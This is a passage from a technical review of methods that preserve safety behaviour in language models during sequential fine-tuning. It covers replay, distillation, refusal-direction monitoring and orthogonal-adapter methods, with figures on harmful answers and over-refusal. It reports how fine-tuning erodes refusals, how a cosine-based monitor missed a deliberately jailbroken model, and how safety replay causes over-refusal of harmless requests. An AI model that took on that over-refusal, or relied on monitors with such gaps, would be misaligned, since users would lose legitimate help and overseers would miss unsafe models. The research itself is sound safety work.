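Producing the data takes about 13 minutes on one high-end GPU, and a developer can reuse them for later tasks.

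Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on each of five harmless tasks separately. They compared their generated data with no safety data and with two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. They had removed all the answers labelled unsafe from both. The figures are the percentages of harmful answers, averaged over four sets of test requests and the five tasks:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
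|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.73 | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.39 | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.25 | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

GR-SAP finished safer than the starting model in every case. It was the safest on three of the four models, and Aegis was slightly safer on Mistral. OLMo 2 is the only one of the four whose developers have released its original safety data. Replaying those data gave 0.60%, almost the same as GR-SAP's 0.50%.

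The losses without protection were at most 8.3 points here, so this was an easier test than the maths task that took Llama 2 to 66.0%. Only 4 of the 20 task scores fell by more than a point. The largest falls were on Mistral, from 56.9% to 52.7% accuracy on medical questions and from 82.4% to 73.1% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The WinoGrande result varied widely between the three runs, so at least one may have gone badly.

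Mixing in 10% of BeaverTails made three of the four models much less safe than using no safety data. Fang and colleagues attribute this to noisy, poorly checked examples. Safety Interleaving used the same dataset in the five-domain sequence, so the steady decline in safety there may partly reflect poor examples and not a limit of replay. However, interleaving was still safer than unprotected training at every step, so the two results don't match exactly.

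GR-SAP's theory is less convincing than its results. Fang and colleagues split the difference between the original safety data and the generated data into two parts:

D(original ‖ generated) = D(original requests ‖ generated requests) + average of D(original answers ‖ model's answers)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They argue that the second part is negligible because a capable model has learned to answer as its safety data taught it to. But an experiment with Llama-3 suggests otherwise. Replaying the model's own uncorrected answers barely helped, giving 5.91% harmful answers compared with 6.28% for no safety data. Filtering the requests made no real difference either (5.99%), and removing the unsafe answers brought the rate down only to 4.99%. Replacing the unsafe answers with refusals cut it to 0.58%.

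Most of the benefit on Llama-3 therefore came from teaching the model to refuse requests it had previously answered. This is closer to new safety training, guided by an outside judge, than to replaying old behaviour. The training made almost no difference to OLMo 2, which gave few unsafe answers to correct.

Adding more of the generated data could also make a model less safe. When Llama-3 was tuned on GSM8K, it gave harmful answers to 0.86% of WildJailbreak prompts when safety examples made up 10% of the data, and to 8.07% when they made up 30%. WildJailbreak was the hardest of the four test sets for most of the models. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra data add noise. Alternatively, the corrected examples may have run out. Unsafe answers usually made up less than 10% of the generated set, so a larger buffer would have to include more examples that the model already answered acceptably,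 and those did little for Llama-3's safety on their own.

Each model trained with GR-SAP learned only one task, so the results don't show whether the protection lasts over a sequence. The method may also teach too much caution. One of Fang and colleagues' examples of an unsafe answer came from Llama-3, which had agreed to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. Many people would consider that request legitimate, and training the model to refuse it could make the model less useful to novelists. Fang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so it may have increased as the harmful scores fell.

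## Which part of replay preserves safety

GR-SAP and DER both replay safety examples, but GR-SAP trains the model on written refusals and answers, while DER trains it to match the starting model's logits. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested these two signals separately. Training on supplied answers made models much safer than they were at the start, but also much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Matching the starting model's logits kept both safety and refusal of harmless requests close to their starting levels, whether those were good or bad.

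### Why the two signals diverge

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado call training on supplied answers supervised exposure. Their loss has one term for each signal:

L = L_task + β × L_answers + α × L_logits

L_answers is the average of −ln p over the tokens of the supplied answer, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token. L_logits is DER's penalty for moving away from the starting model's logits.

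Suppose a starting model complies with half of all harmful requests. For simplicity, assume its first token is either the start of a refusal or the start of a harmful answer, each with a logit of 0. Training on a new task moves these logits to −1 and +1, which cuts the probability of a refusal from 50% to 12%. Distillation pulls the logits back towards 0, and its loss reaches zero when the model refuses half the time again. The exposure loss is still 0.69 at that point and keeps falling as refusal becomes more likely, so training on it pushes the refusal rate well above the original 50%.

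Distillation also restores excessive caution. If the starting model refuses 90% of harmless questions about killing a Python process, distillation brings the refusal rate back to 90%. Training on a helpful answer would lower that rate, but training on many refusals of other requests might raise it further.

Distillation therefore only resists changes to the model's outputs. The model is identical to its teacher when training begins, so L_logits is zero and has no effect until training on the new task changes those outputs. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) recommends matching a starting model's outputs because they carry more information than a written refusal, but its argument assumes that the starting model is well aligned.

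### The factorial experiment

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado switched each signal on or off, which gives four conditions:

- Unprotected training uses neither signal (α = 0, β = 0).
- Experience Replay (ER) uses exposure alone (α = 0, β = 1).
- DER uses distillation alone (α = 1, β = 0).
- DER++ uses both (α = 1, β = 1).

Buzzega and colleagues' DER stores logits during training, so its buffer can preserve errors left by earlier tasks. They proposed DER++ alongside it, adding the correct labels to offset these errors. Here the logits come from the frozen starting model, so any errors they preserve are that model's own.

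The buffer held 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. All came from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only harmful requests that the starting model already refused and harmless ones that it already answered. The buffer therefore contained no requests that the starting model had handled badly, so any improvement on that model had to come from generalisation.

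Replayed examples also had more weight here than in plain mixing, because the trainer averaged the task loss and the replay loss separately within each minibatch. A single replayed example could therefore count as much as all the task examples in the minibatch combined.

Each model learned code completion, German summarisation and science questions in three different orders. The table gives the average results after the last task:

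| Model | Training | Harmful requests answered (HarmBench) | Harmless refused (XSTest) | Harmless refused (OR-Bench hard) | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Starting model | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 9.8 |
| | Unprotected | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 54.1 |
| | ER | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 | 53.2 |
| | DER | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 53.9 |
| | DER++ | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Starting model | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 | 7.3 |
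| | Unprotected | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 | 52.8 |
| | ER | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 | 53.4 |
| | DER | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 | 53.9 |
| | DER++ | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 | 53.7 |

Exposure nearly eliminated harmful answers on both models. On Mistral it cut the attack success rate by 51 percentage points from the starting level, even though the buffer contained no harmful request that Mistral had answered. But Mistral also refused two-thirds of the hard harmless prompts, five times as many as before.

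Distillation kept the attack success rate and over-refusal within about 5 points of their starting levels on both models. Llama-3 therefore still refused three-quarters of the hard harmless prompts, and Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests.

The models learned new tasks about equally well with every method. Code scores, which measure similarity to the reference code, differed by at most 1.1 points between conditions, and scores on the German and science tasks were also similar. The models lost at most 1.2 points on earlier tasks with replay and up to 2.3 points without it. Task scores therefore don't indicate whether a Mistral model refuses 4% or 66% of hard harmless prompts.

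The replay runs had slightly more weight updates than unprotected training and batched the data differently. To check whether these differences affected the results, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran unprotected training through the replay code with both replay losses set to zero. The average attack success rate changed by at most 3.3 points and over-refusal by at most 2.9, far less than the main effects of exposure.

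### What happens when the signals combine

Exposure lowers the attack success rate less when distillation is already present. For Mistral, exposure lowered the rate by 68.6 points compared with no protection, but by 39.6 points when added to distillation. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report the difference, 29.0 points, as the interaction between the two signals. For Llama-3, the interaction was 33.6 points.

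Most of this interaction arises because an attack success rate can't fall below zero. Exposure alone lowered Llama-3's rate by 37.1 points, but distillation alone brought it down to 4.9%, so adding exposure could remove at most 4.9 more points. At least 32.2 of the interaction's 33.6 points were therefore unavoidable.

Over-refusal is a better guide because it had room to rise or fall. Exposure alone raised Mistral's refusals on XSTest by 25.2 points over unprotected training, while adding exposure to distillation raised them by only 9.4 points. Llama-3's refusals rose by 21.4 and 6.0 points, respectively. Distillation therefore limits the over-refusal that exposure causes, at least on XSTest. It helped much less on OR-Bench's hard prompts, where Mistral still refused 60.5% with DER++.

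The mix of examples in the buffer also matters. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated DER++ on Mistral in two task orders with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, again 500 in total. Refusals of hard harmless prompts fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in the first order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the second, while the attack success rate rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%, respectively. This is a worthwhile trade for many uses, but even with the balanced buffer, Mistral refused almost four times as many hard harmless prompts as the starting model did.

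### Results across orders and seeds

Unprotected training and DER++ were both tested on all six task orders. DER++ finished with a lower attack success rate than the starting model in every order, averaging 7.4% for Mistral and 1.1% for Llama-3. It also removed most of the effect of task order. Mistral's final rate ranged from 6.2% to 8.8% and Llama-3's from 0.8% to 2.1%, whereas with unprotected training the rates varied by 18 points for Mistral and 32 for Llama-3. Over-refusal under DER++ was steady too, with Mistral refusing between 56.0% and 67.8% of the hard harmless prompts.

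Results were less favourable on the toxic part of OR-Bench, where Llama-3 answered 4.7% of requests harmfully after DER++, slightly more than the starting model's 4.1%. The rates after ER and DER were 2.5% and 2.9%, but these averages cover only three task orders. All three ended with science or code, so neither method has a result for a sequence ending with German.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also repeated one task order with three random seeds. The standard deviations of the attack success rates were between 0.5 and 2.5 points. On Mistral, ER averaged 1.1% and DER 45.4%, so the difference between them is not due to chance in a single run.

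Over-refusal was less stable. ER's rate on the hard prompts averaged 83.8% across Llama-3's three seeds, compared with 77.2% in the table, which reports a single seed. The other two seeds must have averaged at least 86% for the same order, so the table probably understates how much exposure increases caution in a model that is already cautious.

A smaller check on Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, with all four conditions in one task order, showed the same pattern. Gemma started with an attack success rate of 2.1% and refused 79.0% of the hard harmless prompts. These rates were 1.2% and 91.6% after ER, and 2.1% and 82.4% after DER. The drop in harmful answers under ER was two requests out of 240, so exposure barely improved safety here, while over-refusal rose by 12.6 points.

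### Measuring a refusal direction

If safety behaviour corresponds to some structure inside the model, a developer might monitor that structure instead of testing thousands of answers. The best-known candidate is the refusal direction, a single direction in the model's internal activations. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing it nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests in 13 open models.

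Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the direction at every checkpoint as follows:

1. Run 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts through the model. The harmless ones come from XSTest, so they resemble harmful requests.
2. Record the activation vector at one fixed layer and one token position near the end of each prompt. The layer is 12 for Llama-3 and 16 for Mistral.
3. Subtract the average harmless vector from the average harmful vector. The result, r, is the refusal direction.
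4. Compare r with the starting model's direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

They then tested whether the model still relied on the direction. With r̂ as r scaled to length 1, they replaced every activation x by x − r̂ r̂ᵀ x, which deletes the part of x that lies along r̂. This step is called ablation. They counted refusals of 60 other harmful prompts before and after it:

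| Model | Training | Cosine with starting direction | Refusal rate before ablation | Share of refusals ablation removed | HarmBench ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Starting model | 1.000 | 72% | 42% | 52.1 |
| | Unprotected | 0.737 | 15% | −29% | 69.6 |
| | ER | 0.718 | 99% | 19% | 1.0 |
| | DER | 0.976 | 70% | 32% | 46.7 |
| | DER++ | 0.960 | 94% | 30% | 7.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Starting model | 1.000 | 97% | 69% | 5.8 |
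| | Unprotected | 0.891 | 64% | 65% | 38.3 |
| | ER | 0.827 | 100% | 6% | 1.2 |
| | DER | 0.995 | 98% | 71% | 4.9 |
| | DER++ | 0.992 | 95% | 54% | 1.4 |

The negative figure for unprotected Mistral means that refusals increased after ablation. The figure is relative to a very low refusal rate, so a few prompts could account for it.

### Staying near the old direction did not mean being safer

On Mistral, unprotected training turned the refusal direction by about 43 degrees and ER turned it by about 44, but the unprotected model answered 69.6% of harmful requests and the ER model answered 1.0%. DER and DER++ both kept the direction almost unchanged, yet their attack success rates differed by almost 40 points. The cosine can therefore be used to tell whether training included distillation, but not how safe the model is.

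A cosine slightly below 1 may also be measurement noise. *AnchorRep* (2026) estimated a refusal direction for Llama-3-8B repeatedly, using a different procedure with fewer prompts. Estimates with new seeds had an average cosine of 0.995 with the original estimate, and changes to the prompts or templates never lowered it below 0.94. By that rough standard, DER and DER++ left Llama-3's direction unchanged, while the shifts under unprotected training and ER were larger than noise.

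The ablation results on Llama-3 are harder to explain. Deleting the direction from the DER-trained model removed 71% of its refusals, and the model then refused only about 28% of the harmful prompts. Deleting it from the ER-trained model removed only 6%, and this gap held across three seeds. The direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the ER-trained model, but refusals no longer depended much on it.

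Refusal might have spread over several directions, or moved to a layer that the researchers didn't measure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that refusal can involve several directions. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, ablating one safety direction removed nearly all refusals on some sets of harmful requests, but left 30% to 50% of refusals in categories unrelated to safety.

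The wording of the training data is another possible cause. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with varied openings can make single-direction ablation less effective. Llama-3 normally starts its refusals with one of a few stock phrases, so training it on WildJailbreak's refusals may have taught it other ways to refuse. Nobody has tested this on the ER models.

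Other researchers try to protect the refusal direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the direction drifted in three models during instruction tuning, mostly early on, and suggested that this drift may contribute to the loss of safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tries to keep models safe by preserving the geometry of the refusal direction during fine-tuning. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a defence called SafeHold reduced the average rotation of harmfulness-related directions from 54.4 to 20.4 degrees when the training data were harmful. It also raised the probability that an answer opened with a refusal from 0.03–0.07 to 0.34–0.77.

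These results are compatible with the factorial experiment. When fine-tuning destroys safety, any method that limits change will tend to preserve both the direction and the refusals. Exposure doesn't follow this pattern because it changes the model a great deal and makes it refuse more. Keeping the direction in place can't make an unsafe model safe, though it may help preserve the safety a model already has.

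### The direction as a monitoring signal

Evidence from publicly available fine-tuned models also counts against relying on the cosine. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measured it in 20 such models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and found only a weak rank correlation with overall degradation, about 0.3 or less in absolute value. Their degradation score averages harmful answers, help with cyberattacks, over-refusal and general ability, so a weak correlation with the average could hide a stronger one with safety. Their three judge models also all agreed on only 22.4% of answers, and noisy scores weaken any correlation.

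A more serious problem is that the cosine depends on how it is measured. For several models, changing the layer or the token positions moved it by about 0.5. One 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had a cosine of 1.00 even though its developer had fine-tuned it specifically to jailbreak it. The fine-tuning changed only layers 48 to 63, but Han and Takahashi measured the direction at layer 28.

A low cosine shows that something has changed, so it is a reason to run the behavioural tests, but they are still worth running when the cosine is high. The cosine does not show whether the model now refuses too little or too much.

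### Choosing a signal for a given starting model

The choice depends mainly on how the starting model behaves and on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose 1,000 requests to Mistral include 10 harmful ones like HarmBench's and 50 harmless ones as difficult as OR-Bench's hard set. At the rates in the first table, the models would make roughly these errors:

| Training | Harmful requests answered (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 50) |
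|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5 | 7 |
| DER | 5 | 9 |
| DER++ | 1 | 30 |
| ER | 0 | 33 |

Distillation alone is the wrong choice for a weakly aligned model such as Mistral, because it preserves the model's harmful answers. DER++ is a better default than ER if it matters that ordinary users get answers to harmless requests. Its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless requests was 11 percentage points lower than ER's, though its rate of harmful answers was 6 points higher. Including as many harmless examples as harmful ones should reduce over-refusal further.

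Another option is to make the model safer first and then preserve the result. In experiments by Alssum and colleagues, DER used logits from a model that had just received safety training and kept the attack success rate below 1% after one harmless update. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gets a safer teacher by adding safety instructions to the prompt of a frozen copy of the model. Neither approach has results for a long sequence of tasks that starts with a weakly aligned model.

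For a model such as Llama-3, which rarely gives harmful answers but refuses too much, distillation is the safer default. Exposure could prevent only a few more harmful answers, and it made the model more cautious. On Llama-3, DER++ gave about 8 fewer harmful answers than DER on 240 HarmBench requests, but about 15 more refusals on 250 XSTest prompts. DER++ is reasonable where preventing those few harmful answers matters a great deal.

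None of the three replay methods made Llama-3 noticeably less cautious. To do that, the buffer would probably need to pair harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses with helpful answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's selection rule excluded those requests, so they did not test this.

The study also tested only one buffer size, one adapter rank and a weight of 1 for each active signal, so the best settings remain unknown. A smaller β might keep most of exposure's safety benefit with less over-refusal. The tests used fixed requests, not attacks optimised against each finished model. All three models started out either unsafe or over-cautious, so the study provides no direct evidence about models that are already safe and helpful, for which distillation should be most useful.

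## Adapters that keep tasks in separate subspaces

Unlike replay, orthogonal-subspace methods such as O-LoRA don't need a stock of safety examples, which someone fine-tuning a downloaded model may not have. They try to prevent forgetting by having each new task change the weights in directions that earlier tasks did not use. O-LoRA roughly halved the rate of harmful answers in one study of sequential fine-tuning but barely improved safety in another. Its design gives little reason to expect it to preserve safety reliably, because it protects only what the model learned through earlier adapters, and the model learned to refuse before the first adapter was added.

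### How O-LoRA works

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*. For each task t, a developer does the following:

1. Freeze every earlier adapter and add a new one, the pair B_t and A_t, to the query and value matrices in the model's attention layers.
2. Train the new adapter on the task, with a penalty for overlap between its directions and those of the earlier adapters.
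3. Add all the adapters to the original weights, so that the model stays the same size and no one has to tell it which task a prompt belongs to.

After t tasks, a layer with input x computes (W + B_1A_1 + … + B_tA_t)x. The new adapter's contribution is always a combination of the columns of B_t, so those columns set the directions in which it can move the layer's output. The training loss is

L = L_task + λ × Σ ‖B_iᵀB_t‖², summed over i = 1 to t − 1

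Each entry of B_iᵀB_t is the dot product of an old column and a new one, so the penalty is zero only when every new column is orthogonal to every old one. Wang, Chen and colleagues swap the letters A and B in their notation. They assume that an adapter's columns approximate the gradient directions of the task it learned, so they don't need to store old gradients or old data.

They usually set λ to 0.5, but raised it to 5 for the last four tasks of one 15-task sequence and cut it to 0.02 for a single task in another sequence. The best λ seems to vary by task, so a developer would have to find it by experiment.

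O-LoRA reduces forgetting of earlier tasks, as it was designed to. On five text-classification tasks, a T5-large model that retrained the same adapter on each task in turn finished with an average accuracy of 43.7%. Freezing each adapter and adding a new one for the next task raised this to 66.4%, and adding the orthogonality penalty raised it to 75.8%, compared with 80.0% for training on all five tasks at once. Most of the gain therefore came from using separate adapters, not from keeping them orthogonal.

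### A two-dimensional example

In a layer with two outputs and rank-1 adapters, each B is a single column. Suppose the first task's adapter has b_1 = (1, 0), so it can change only the first output. During training on the second task, the new adapter reaches b_2 = (0.6, 0.8). The overlap is b_1 · b_2 = 0.6, its square is 0.36, and with λ = 0.5 the penalty adds 0.18 to the loss. Training can remove this penalty by moving b_2 to (0, 0.8). The second adapter then changes only the second output and leaves the first adapter's change to the first output intact.

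Suppose the original weights turn a harmful request into the output (0, 1), and the model refuses whenever the second number is above 0.5. Suppose also that A_2 multiplies b_2 by −0.75 for this request. The adapter then adds (0, −0.6), which changes the output to (0, 0.4), so the model stops refusing even though the penalty is zero throughout. The overlapping adapter would have added (−0.45, −0.6) and also stopped the refusal.

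Here the penalty forces the new adapter into the one direction that refusal depends on. A real layer has thousands of outputs, so the penalty would not force this, but nothing in the loss would prevent it either.

In the example, halving b_2 and doubling A_2 leaves their product unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so a low penalty does not prove that two adapters are close to orthogonal. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, would limit this rescaling, but Wang, Chen and colleagues set it to zero in their T5 experiments.

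### What the penalty leaves exposed

On the first task there are no earlier adapters, so the penalty is an empty sum and O-LoRA is the same as ordinary LoRA. This lack of added protection matters because the first task caused most of the safety loss in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's unprotected three-task sequences.

From the second task onwards, the penalty protects the first task's adapter, but it still doesn't protect the original weights that produce refusals. Guo and colleagues likewise criticise O-LoRA for having no mechanism to protect a behaviour.

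The penalty could still help indirectly. If ordinary tasks tend to erode refusals in similar directions, the penalty would not prevent damage from the first task, but it would hinder later tasks from adding to it. It would equally hinder a later task from undoing the damage. No one has tested this explanation.

There is some evidence that O-LoRA preserves older skills. Wang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on Alpaca's general instructions, after which it scored 37.5% on the MMLU exam questions. After they trained it on the five classification tasks, its score fell to 33.6% with O-LoRA, 28.6% with separate adapters and 23.3% with a single reused adapter, which is no better than guessing. They did not test refusals, and the original LLaMA-7B had no safety training to lose.

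A developer who does the safety training could close the gap by storing it as an adapter and treating it as the first task. Someone who has only the finished weights would need another way to find the directions to avoid, such as estimating them from safety examples.

### Conflicting safety results

Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with O-LoRA on medicine, law and code. The model's composite score for refusal, truthfulness and bias fell from 91.4 to 48.7, compared with 43.6 for unprotected LoRA. O-LoRA scored lowest of the seven protective methods they compared. Average performance on the three domains was 60.1, compared with 62.7 without protection.

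Under the optimised-string attack, the O-LoRA model refused 34.8% of harmful requests, 3.6 percentage points more than the unprotected model. That difference is no larger than the standard deviation of either figure.

Bach and colleagues used O-LoRA as a comparison for their own method, which filters the training data, and it did much better. They trained three models on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order:

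| Model | AdvBench ASR, unprotected | AdvBench ASR, O-LoRA | Task accuracy, unprotected | Task accuracy, O-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 ± 13.6 | 16.5 ± 19.7 | 59.1 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 ± 22.5 | 23.3 ± 28.0 | 46.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 ± 7.7 | 6.8 ± 6.5 | 54.2 | 58.8 |

The figures are averages over the checkpoints. On HarmBench, which was run only on Llama-3.1, the attack success rate fell from 27.8% to 10.0%. The spreads there were much smaller, at 3.7 and 1.4 points, so this result is more consistent evidence that O-LoRA helped.

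Some models were much less safe than the AdvBench averages suggest. Llama-3.1 had a mean attack success rate of 23.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.0 points. Since the rate can't go below zero, at least one checkpoint must have answered 45% or more of the harmful requests to produce a spread that wide.

O-LoRA also made Qwen2.5 worse at its new tasks. Just after training on maths, the model solved 56.6% of the problems, compared with 67.1% for unprotected training. By the end of the sequence it solved 40.4%, compared with 64.5%. The other two models scored higher on their tasks with O-LoRA than without it, so its safety gains there did not come from learning less.

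Task order mattered at least as much as the method. Bach and colleagues tried two more orders on Llama-3.1, both also starting with general instructions. O-LoRA's attack success rate was 1.2% when medical questions came second and 4.0% when reading comprehension did, compared with 23.3% in the original order, where maths came second. The rate for elastic weight consolidation, which had barely helped in the original order, also fell, from 40.2% to 15.5% and 12.8%. Bach and colleagues don't report results for the new orders without a protective method, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement O-LoRA caused.

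The unprotected first task was probably not the main problem for this model. If the 1.2% in these runs is an average over four checkpoints, like most of the paper's results, no checkpoint can have exceeded 4.8%, including the one after general instructions. The original order began with the same task, so most of the damage in that order probably came later, when the penalty was already active.

### Why the two studies might disagree

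Part of the disagreement may come from differences in scoring. A gain of 5.1 points on the composite equals a total of 15.3 points across refusal, truthfulness and bias. If all of it were refusal, it would be close to the 17.8-point improvement Bach and colleagues found on HarmBench. Some of it was probably truthfulness, because O-LoRA raised TruthfulQA scores by 2 to 5 points in their experiments. The small gain under attack also suggests that refusal improved by less than 15 points.

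Another difference is that Guo and colleagues report O-LoRA's score at the end of the sequence, while the table above includes scores from early checkpoints, which may have lost less safety.

Heavier training is another plausible cause. Guo and colleagues made three passes through each task, while Bach and colleagues made one pass at half the learning rate. Larger weight changes could overwhelm whatever incidental protection O-LoRA provides. The two studies also had no models in common.

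O-LoRA's lack of protection during the first task explains little of its weak result on Llama 2. Without protection, training on medicine lowered safety by 13.1 points, and O-LoRA's formula gives it no way to reduce that loss. Training on law and code then lowered safety by another 34.7 points. The penalty could in principle have reduced this further loss, but O-LoRA reduced it by only 5.1 points.

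The two versions of O-LoRA may not be the same either. Guo and colleagues put adapters on four attention matrices instead of the original two, and neither study reports the penalty weight it used. Too small a weight would make O-LoRA behave like ordinary LoRA, while too large a weight could explain the poor maths scores on Qwen2.5. Until someone runs one implementation on both sets of tasks, O-LoRA can't be relied on to prevent the loss of safety, though it may reduce that loss.

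### InfLoRA and GainLoRA on TRACE

O-LoRA's penalty, as defined in the paper, applies to the adapters' outputs. A new adapter can satisfy it and still change what the model does with prompts from old tasks, as long as the change is in a new direction. Two later methods address this problem by controlling how the adapter responds to old inputs.

InfLoRA chooses the input-side matrix A_t before training so that it is orthogonal to the gradients of the old tasks, then freezes it and trains only B_t. The new task can therefore change the weights only within a subspace fixed in advance, whereas O-LoRA only discourages overlap between the tasks' subspaces. At the same rank, InfLoRA trains half as many parameters as O-LoRA on Llama-2-7B.

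Liang and Li (2025), in *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models*, add a gate to each adapter. Their method, GainLoRA, computes

(W + a_1B_1A_1 + … + a_tB_tA_t)x

where each a_i is a number between 0 and 1. A small three-layer network calculates it from the average of the prompt's token embeddings, the vectors that represent its words. O-LoRA and InfLoRA in effect fix every a_i at 1. Before training on task t, GainLoRA sets up the new gate so that it outputs zero for old-task prompts. During training, it removes any part of the gate's update that would change this. The new adapter then contributes almost nothing on old tasks, while its gate opens for the new one.

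The gates prevent developers from merging the adapters into the weights, but they add only about 0.5% to Llama-2-7B's arithmetic per prompt. Developers can also combine GainLoRA with either of the other methods, which still determines how the new adapter learns.

Liang and Li trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on TRACE's eight tasks with each combination. The last column is the General Ability Delta, calculated from their scores:

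| Method | Average task score | Forgetting | MMLU | GSM8K | BoolQ | General Ability Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 46.13 | 26.54 | 70.46 | |
| O-LoRA | 41.04 | 8.05 | 32.87 | 13.42 | 56.88 | −8.57 |
| GainLoRA with O-LoRA | 48.10 | 0.99 | 33.33 | 18.57 | 59.69 | −5.89 |
| InfLoRA | 47.67 | 2.25 | 40.86 | 15.69 | 65.29 | −3.70 |
| GainLoRA with InfLoRA | 49.15 | 0.89 | 44.25 | 21.30 | 68.81 | −1.19 |

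O-LoRA did not protect the starting model's skills here. Its delta of −8.57 is worse than the −7.03 of the unprotected LoRA model in the original TRACE experiment, although differences in training make that comparison rough. It lost 13 points on MMLU, which is hard to reconcile with the 4-point loss that Wang, Chen and colleagues found after five classification tasks. The model acquired its general skills, like its safety, before any adapter existed, so this result is a warning that O-LoRA's incidental protection can vary widely.

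GainLoRA with InfLoRA is much more encouraging because the model kept 80% of its grade-school arithmetic skill, but the results include no test of refusals. With both versions of GainLoRA, the model forgot almost the same small amount of the eight tasks, but one version lost five times as much general skill as the other, so the forgetting score again did not reflect damage to older behaviour.

The gates might help or harm safety. They shut for prompts that resemble the old tasks. Harmful requests are not among those tasks, so neither constraint covers them. A request for malware could open a coding adapter's gate as an ordinary programming question does. A developer could require new gates to stay shut for harmful requests too, but Liang and Li did not try this.

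### Protecting the largest directions in the original weights

*Sculpting Subspaces* (Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2025) constrains full fine-tuning instead of using adapters. Its adaptive SVD method can protect the starting weights from the first task onward, which O-LoRA can't do. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a weight matrix as a sum of separate input-to-output mappings, each with a strength called its singular value. The method treats the strongest mappings as established knowledge and uses the weak ones for new tasks.

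Before each task, it decomposes every weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ and decides how much to protect. It scores a layer's importance I by how similar the layer's outputs are to its inputs, scaled so that the average layer scores 1. The protected fraction of the singular directions is then

r = 0.1 + I × (0.8 − 0.1)

An average layer protects 80% of its directions, and one with half the average importance protects 45%. During training, the method changes each gradient G to

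G_new = G − U_high U_highᵀ G V_high V_highᵀ

where U_high and V_high hold the protected output and input directions. This removes only the part of the update that connects a protected input to a protected output. Suppose W has 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the method protects the larger value. If G has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the projection sets the 1 to zero and keeps the rest. After a step of size 0.1, the input (1, 0) gives (3, −0.3) instead of (3, 0). The main response survives, but the model's output on an established input has still changed. In a square matrix with 80% of the directions protected on each side, 36% of the possible changes remain free.

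On the five classification tasks, halving both settings in the formula that determines the amount of protection cut Llama-2-7B's final accuracy from 79.6% to 51.5%. Nayak and colleagues also used a simpler schedule that protects a fraction (i − 1)/n of the directions for task i of n. That schedule protects nothing during the first task, leaving the same gap as O-LoRA. They don't say which schedule produced their TRACE results.

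Refusals also may not depend on the strongest directions. Nayak and colleagues supported their assumption by deleting weak directions from an 8-billion-parameter Granite model and finding that performance often held up, but none of the six general benchmarks they used tests refusal. Safety training may make fairly small changes to the pre-trained weights, and the method could leave those changes unprotected.

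After training on TRACE, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average task score of 48.4 with adaptive SVD and 41.3 with O-LoRA. The paper compares these with 23.0 for unprotected fine-tuning, but that figure matches TRACE's run on 500 examples per task. Unprotected fine-tuning on the full 5,000 scored 48.7, so adaptive SVD may not have improved task scores. With adaptive SVD, the model kept most of its general skills, losing an average of only 0.6 points across the six tests, but its arithmetic score fell from 26.1% to 7.7%.

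Nayak and colleagues are unusual in also reporting TRACE's pairwise comparisons for instruction following and safety. The figures are the percentages of comparisons with the starting model that each trained model won, tied or lost:

| Training | Instructions: won | Tied | Lost | Safety: won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of task data | 10 | 18 | 72 | 0 | 88 | 12 |
| Unprotected LoRA | 3 | 4 | 94 | 0 | 86 | 14 |
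| Unprotected full fine-tuning | 14 | 34 | 53 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Adaptive SVD | 24 | 56 | 20 | 18 | 78 | 4 |

On instruction following, Adaptive SVD was the only method whose model won more comparisons than it lost. It lost 20% of them, while unprotected full fine-tuning lost 53%. O-LoRA is missing from the table, so the results can't show whether constraining full fine-tuning works better than separating adapters.

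The safety columns have the same weaknesses as TRACE's original safety test. Adaptive SVD won 18% of the comparisons, while the other methods won none. This may be because the starting model gave some mildly harmful answers, the judge preferred the new model's way of refusing, or the new model became more cautious.

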